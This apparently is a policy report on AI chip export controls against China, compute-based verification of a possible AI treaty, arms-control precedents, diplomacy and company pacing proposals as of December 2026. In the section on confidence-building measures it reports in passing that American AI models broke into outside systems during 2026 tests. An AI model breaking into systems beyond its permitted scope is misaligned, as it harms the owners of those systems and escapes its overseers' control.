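Governments have had little success in controlling code and mathematics, but AI also needs chips. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, but a state that wants more chips has to buy, make or steal each one, and few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of the world's leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and three firms supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds them data. Officials can therefore count advanced chips, track shipments and refuse export licences.

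A country needs chips to run an AI model even when the model's weights are public. One running copy of Kimi K3 occupies up to eighteen chips, so a country with few chips can run only a few copies and has fewer left for training a better model.

### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Nvidia designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, and regulators lowered the limits in response. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, a requirement restated in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The policy has changed direction several times:

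| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on sales to China of chips at least as capable as the A100 |
| October and November 2023 | Lower limits, and licences for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing scheme, which the government never enforced |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China |
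| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies |

The January 2026 change loosened the controls considerably. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter could ship to China at most half as many H200s as it had shipped to American customers. An American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that sales had stalled on both sides by November. Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s despite holding some licences, and Beijing had withheld approval for about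 600,000 of the chips.

Chinese companies had meanwhile got round the controls legally by renting chips in other countries. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of the AI computing available to Chinese companies. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reports that the bill to let regulators control such rentals passed the House by 369 votes to 22 but was still in a Senate committee in March.

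The November rule instead controls the supply of chips to data centres that give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing. Morrison Foerster put the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Regulators count linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one large job among several small sites.

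The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so in early December 2026 most statements about the rule's effects were forecasts.

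### Whether the controls slow China

The best evidence that the controls work is that China can make so few AI chips itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, which will be equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate of 1 to 2 per cent of American production. Memory is the main bottleneck. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

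Chinese companies also say they are short of chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models (ABC News, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Alibaba said it might build fewer data centres than planned. An analyst told Kok and colleagues that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

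The controls also fail to stop some smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is making about 430,000 of its 2026 chips with foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and another 80,000 with newly smuggled memory, which together make up about a third of its production. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports that the cloud company Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

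Scarcity has also helped China's chip industry. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs* reports that the best Chinese chips now outperform Nvidia's H20 by 50 to 150 per cent. However, Nvidia deliberately weakened the H20 to comply with the controls, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as the H100, which dates from 2022. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that scarcity also pushed Chinese developers to make their models more efficient, but it shows only that the two happened together. Beijing had been trying to replace foreign chips since well before 2022, and its refusal of the H200s suggests that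 it would have continued even if Washington had kept allowing sales.

The short lag between American and Chinese models is harder to explain given such a large gap in chips. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a developer with a tenth of a rival's computing can repeat the rival's training run after about two years. But Chinese open-weight models have matched American ones in cyber tests after four to seven months. Their developers also relied on resources not counted in Huawei's production figures, including older Nvidia chips, rented computing, published research and distillation. The United States is now restricting two of these at once, so 2027 will be a better test of the controls than any earlier year.

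Even if the lag stays short, a shortage of chips limits how much a country can do with a good model. The shortage affects anything that needs many copies of the model at once, such as running thousands of agents against different networks or serving a whole army, but it hardly affects a criminal group that needs one copy for one attack.

### AI and earlier arms control

Chip controls are something one state does to another, whereas an arms agreement restricts both. AI compares poorly with the weapons that states have limited before:

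| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can outsiders separate military from civilian use?** | Partly: bombs need purer uranium than most power stations | Partly: nerve agents have almost no civilian use, but many ingredients do | Hardly: one fermenter can make vaccines or weapons | Hardly: the same weights serve both |
| **What can inspectors count?** | Missiles, and kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Tonnes of agents and ingredients | Very little, since a small sample can be grown into a large stock | Chips, but not copies of a model |
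| **How many actors?** | Nine armed states | Thousands of industrial plants | Laboratories and firms in almost every country | A few developers at first, and anyone within months |
| **How easy is inspection?** | Intrusive but routine | Intrusive but routine | No agreed system | Possible at data centres, but untried |

Because chemical weapons can be counted, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 were able to confirm in 2023 that member states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But the inspectors could not count what a state had failed to declare, and Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined.

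*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) rates AI as less favourable for arms control than the successful cases on most of eight dimensions, though the ratings are one researcher's judgement. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) describes AI and cyber capabilities as mostly resistant to formal treaties, because states cannot count them or monitor them from a distance.

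In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) groups advanced AI with the internet, radio and automation, which do no physical damage until someone connects them to a machine. Dumbacher finds that states have managed these technologies with informal arrangements at best. Radio is a partial exception. States accepted a binding treaty on frequencies because interference spoils everyone's signals, but the treaty leaves military radio almost entirely free. Governments might agree to something similar for AI, with binding rules on civilian accidents and few on military use.

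States also need a reason to accept limits. Hatz describes research on the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible two decades later, once both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. If Washington proposed a limit on AI training while denying China chips, Beijing could see the proposal much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

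### Why states cannot declare their cyber weapons

A state can tell a rival that it has 400 missiles without making them less usable, but describing a cyber weapon in detail can make it useless. Suppose a government declares that it can shut down a certain make of power-grid controller through a flaw in its login page. The rival's engineers can repair the flaw within days, and its hackers can use the same method against other countries. If the government gives only a vague description, the rival cannot confirm that the weapon exists or that the government later gave it up. Deleting the file in front of witnesses would not prove that the weapon was gone, because there may be other copies.

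A state that discloses a software flaw can lose the use of its own exploit. The National Security Agency reportedly warned Microsoft of a flaw after losing control of an exploit for it, which later helped NotPetya to spread. The resulting patch made the exploit useless against every updated computer.

This paradox is milder for AI models. A developer can publish a model's score on a cyber range without revealing a flaw in any real product, and the model works just as well afterwards. Confirming the score is harder, since a rival's testers would need access to the model and could use its answers for distillation. AI may also reduce how much a state loses by disclosing an exploit. As different searchers find the same flaws more often, a secret exploit is likely to lose its value soon anyway.

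### How verification through compute could work

Because chips are countable, most proposals for checking an AI agreement begin with them. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines a treaty in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Both could go on developing AI, but neither could surprise the other with a very large project. Such a system might work in these steps:

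1. *Register the chips.* Manufacturers record the serial number and buyer of every advanced chip, and owners report each resale, move and breakdown.
2. *Declare the data centres.* Each state lists its large sites. The other compares the list with satellite images, electricity use and chip shipments.
3. *Record the work.* Chips keep logs of how much computing each job uses, in a form that their owners cannot alter without leaving traces.
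4. *Check the training runs.* A joint agency compares the logs with the declarations. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips also save occasional snapshots of a model's weights. Inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of training and see whether it led from one snapshot to the next.
5. *Investigate discrepancies.* If chips or computing are missing from the accounts, inspectors visit the site. The two states agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what follows from one.

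The accounts would have to be very complete. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and training typically achieves around 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 8,000 hidden chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year, the threshold in the Biden administration's rule on model weights. Those chips would be less than 1 per cent of what Huawei will make in 2026. Reaching a threshold of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year would take ten times as many chips, about 9 per cent of Huawei's output, which would be much harder to hide. A treaty aimed only at the largest projects would therefore be easier to enforce, but it would let more dangerous models through.

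Monitoring also reveals secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts this problem for any technology with many uses, and Daley argues that AI makes it worse. A rival could use a series of usage logs to learn how often a company runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, and could learn more by later analysing the same logs with a better model. A state that fears this will share less. Its rival will then be less sure that the state is complying and will demand more access.

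Governments have to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable, because instruments can't settle that question. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number was based on seismology, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise treat every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that verification is impossible.

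### What compute checks would miss

Like the Biden administration's rule on model weights, a treaty with a fixed threshold would cover less as methods improved. If efficiency tripled each year, about 900 hidden chips could do two years from now what takes 8,000 today. Governments would have to keep lowering the treaty's threshold, which would bring more data centres and more commercial secrets within its scope.

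Monitors would miss small, specialised models. The drug-discovery model that identified possible biochemical weapons, for example, needed far less computing than any frontier model. Monitors could also miss improvements to an existing model, such as the further training that turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro. Users can also get better results from a finished model by letting it spend more time on each problem.

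Such a system also could not cover weights that are already public. It could warn of the next large advance, but the warning would be useful only if it came during training. Once a state has finished a model and copied it, inspectors can only report what happened.

Most chips in use today were not built to keep logs that would satisfy a hostile government. Before governments could rely on such a treaty, engineers would need to add monitoring equipment to existing data centres and test whether an owner could fool it. Daley also wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collect, keep and pass on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but not for a whole treaty when a state is trying to cheat.

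China would have to register Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. That would mean admitting to smuggled parts, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty for them. American export controls make a registry harder to build over time, because as Chinese companies switch to domestic chips, a registry kept by Washington alone would cover a smaller share of the chips they use.

The preparatory work could follow a nuclear precedent. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect explosions, and negotiators later used the results in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. AI changes too fast for two decades of testing. Daley suggests short rounds instead, which companies and government agencies could begin separately before any negotiation. That seems worthwhile even without a treaty, because the equipment tested would also help companies notice stolen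 computing power.

### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty limits how capable an AI model may be, how much computing a state may use or which cyber weapons it may hold. In early December 2026 the main international efforts stood as follows:

| Effort | Position | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Experts have two years to draft rules | Undecided |
| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | Planned for 2027 | No text yet |
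| Understanding between the US and Chinese presidents, 2024 | People should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | No |
| UN resolutions on military AI | Governments are exchanging views | No |
| UN norms for states' conduct in cyberspace, 2015 | A permanent forum continues the discussion | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Excludes national defence | Yes, for states that ratify it once it is in force |

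The Geneva decision of 21 November ended 13 years of discussion about whether to write rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks concern weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding. A system like Maven, in which an officer approves each strike, could fall outside the talks even if the officer has only seconds to decide.

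Nine days later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the prime minister's office said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek the Manchester Compact, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China belong to the G20, so the compact could reach further than an agreement among allies. But the group works by consensus, and its declarations are political commitments.

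Relations between the United States and China matter most for frontier models. Presidents Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons in November 2024. In the talks of July 2026, the two governments argued about distillation. The Trump administration then issued its rule on rented chips while the president was preparing to meet Xi in Asia, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Washington might have wanted leverage, but a rule that takes effect at once also gives China less reason to trust a US offer of restraint.

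Existing law still applies when states use AI. The rules of war require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever software the commanders use. A state that makes a nerve agent breaks the Chemical Weapons Convention even if it used an AI model to design the agent. These rules restrict what a state does with AI but place almost no limits on which models it can build.

### Company proposals to slow down

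AI companies have begun to propose limits of their own. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue.

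The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using *perplexity* as the measure.

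Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each piece of text that actually comes next. If a model gives three successive pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and can be measured on text the model has never seen, and scores tend to improve smoothly as developers use more computing.

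Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kimi K3.1 Pro supports the first and last objections. Reinforcement learning made it far better at attacks than K3 without a new base model, so a limit on the base model's perplexity would have treated the two alike.

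Using several measures, such as cyber ranges and tests of biological knowledge, would make a limit harder to game than using a single one, but also harder to agree on. Any limit would also require outsiders to test companies' unreleased models. Chinese developers have little reason to accept a limit designed by their American rivals, particularly if it left them a few months behind. But if American companies slowed down alone, the open-weight models behind them would catch up sooner.

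### Norms where nobody can check limits

States can still agree on conduct when they cannot verify what others possess. Péczeli suggests that nuclear powers promise not to launch cyber operations against one another's nuclear forces or the systems that command them. An intruder in those systems could make a government fear that it was about to lose its weapons, and so tempt it to use them first. The promise would be hard to verify, but each side could threaten to respond in kind if the other broke it. Informal commitments like this are quicker to negotiate than treaties, need no ratification and are easier to revise as technology changes.

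*Confidence-building measures* are smaller steps that reduce misunderstanding between states, such as hotlines and advance notice of military exercises. They could also cover accidents involving AI. During tests in the summer of 2026, American models broke into outside systems. If one of them had entered a Chinese hospital's network, the Chinese government could easily have taken it for an attack by the American government. An agreement to report such accidents within hours would place little burden on either country and would not require either to reveal how its models work.

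One objection is that norms restrain only those already willing to comply. In a 2015 report, experts from 20 countries, including Russia, agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure through cyber operations in peacetime. The UN General Assembly endorsed the report that December, the same month that Russian hackers caused a blackout in Ukraine.

Another agreement from 2015 had a more mixed result. Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for their own firms. The security firm FireEye found that Chinese break-ins had fallen sharply by the middle of 2016, but the fall had begun about a year before the agreement. The United States had also threatened sanctions shortly before the two presidents met, and that threat may have done more than the promise to reduce the break-ins. By late 2018 American officials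 were accusing China of breaking its promise.

A norm that some states break can still help others respond, because they do not first have to argue about whether the act was acceptable. It can also make a stronger agreement easier to reach. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but did not provide for inspections, and Italy, which had ratified it, used mustard gas in Ethiopia ten years later. Most armies in the Second World War did not use their chemical weapons, though largely for fear of retaliation. When governments negotiated inspections half a century later, they no longer had to persuade one another that poison gas was wrong.
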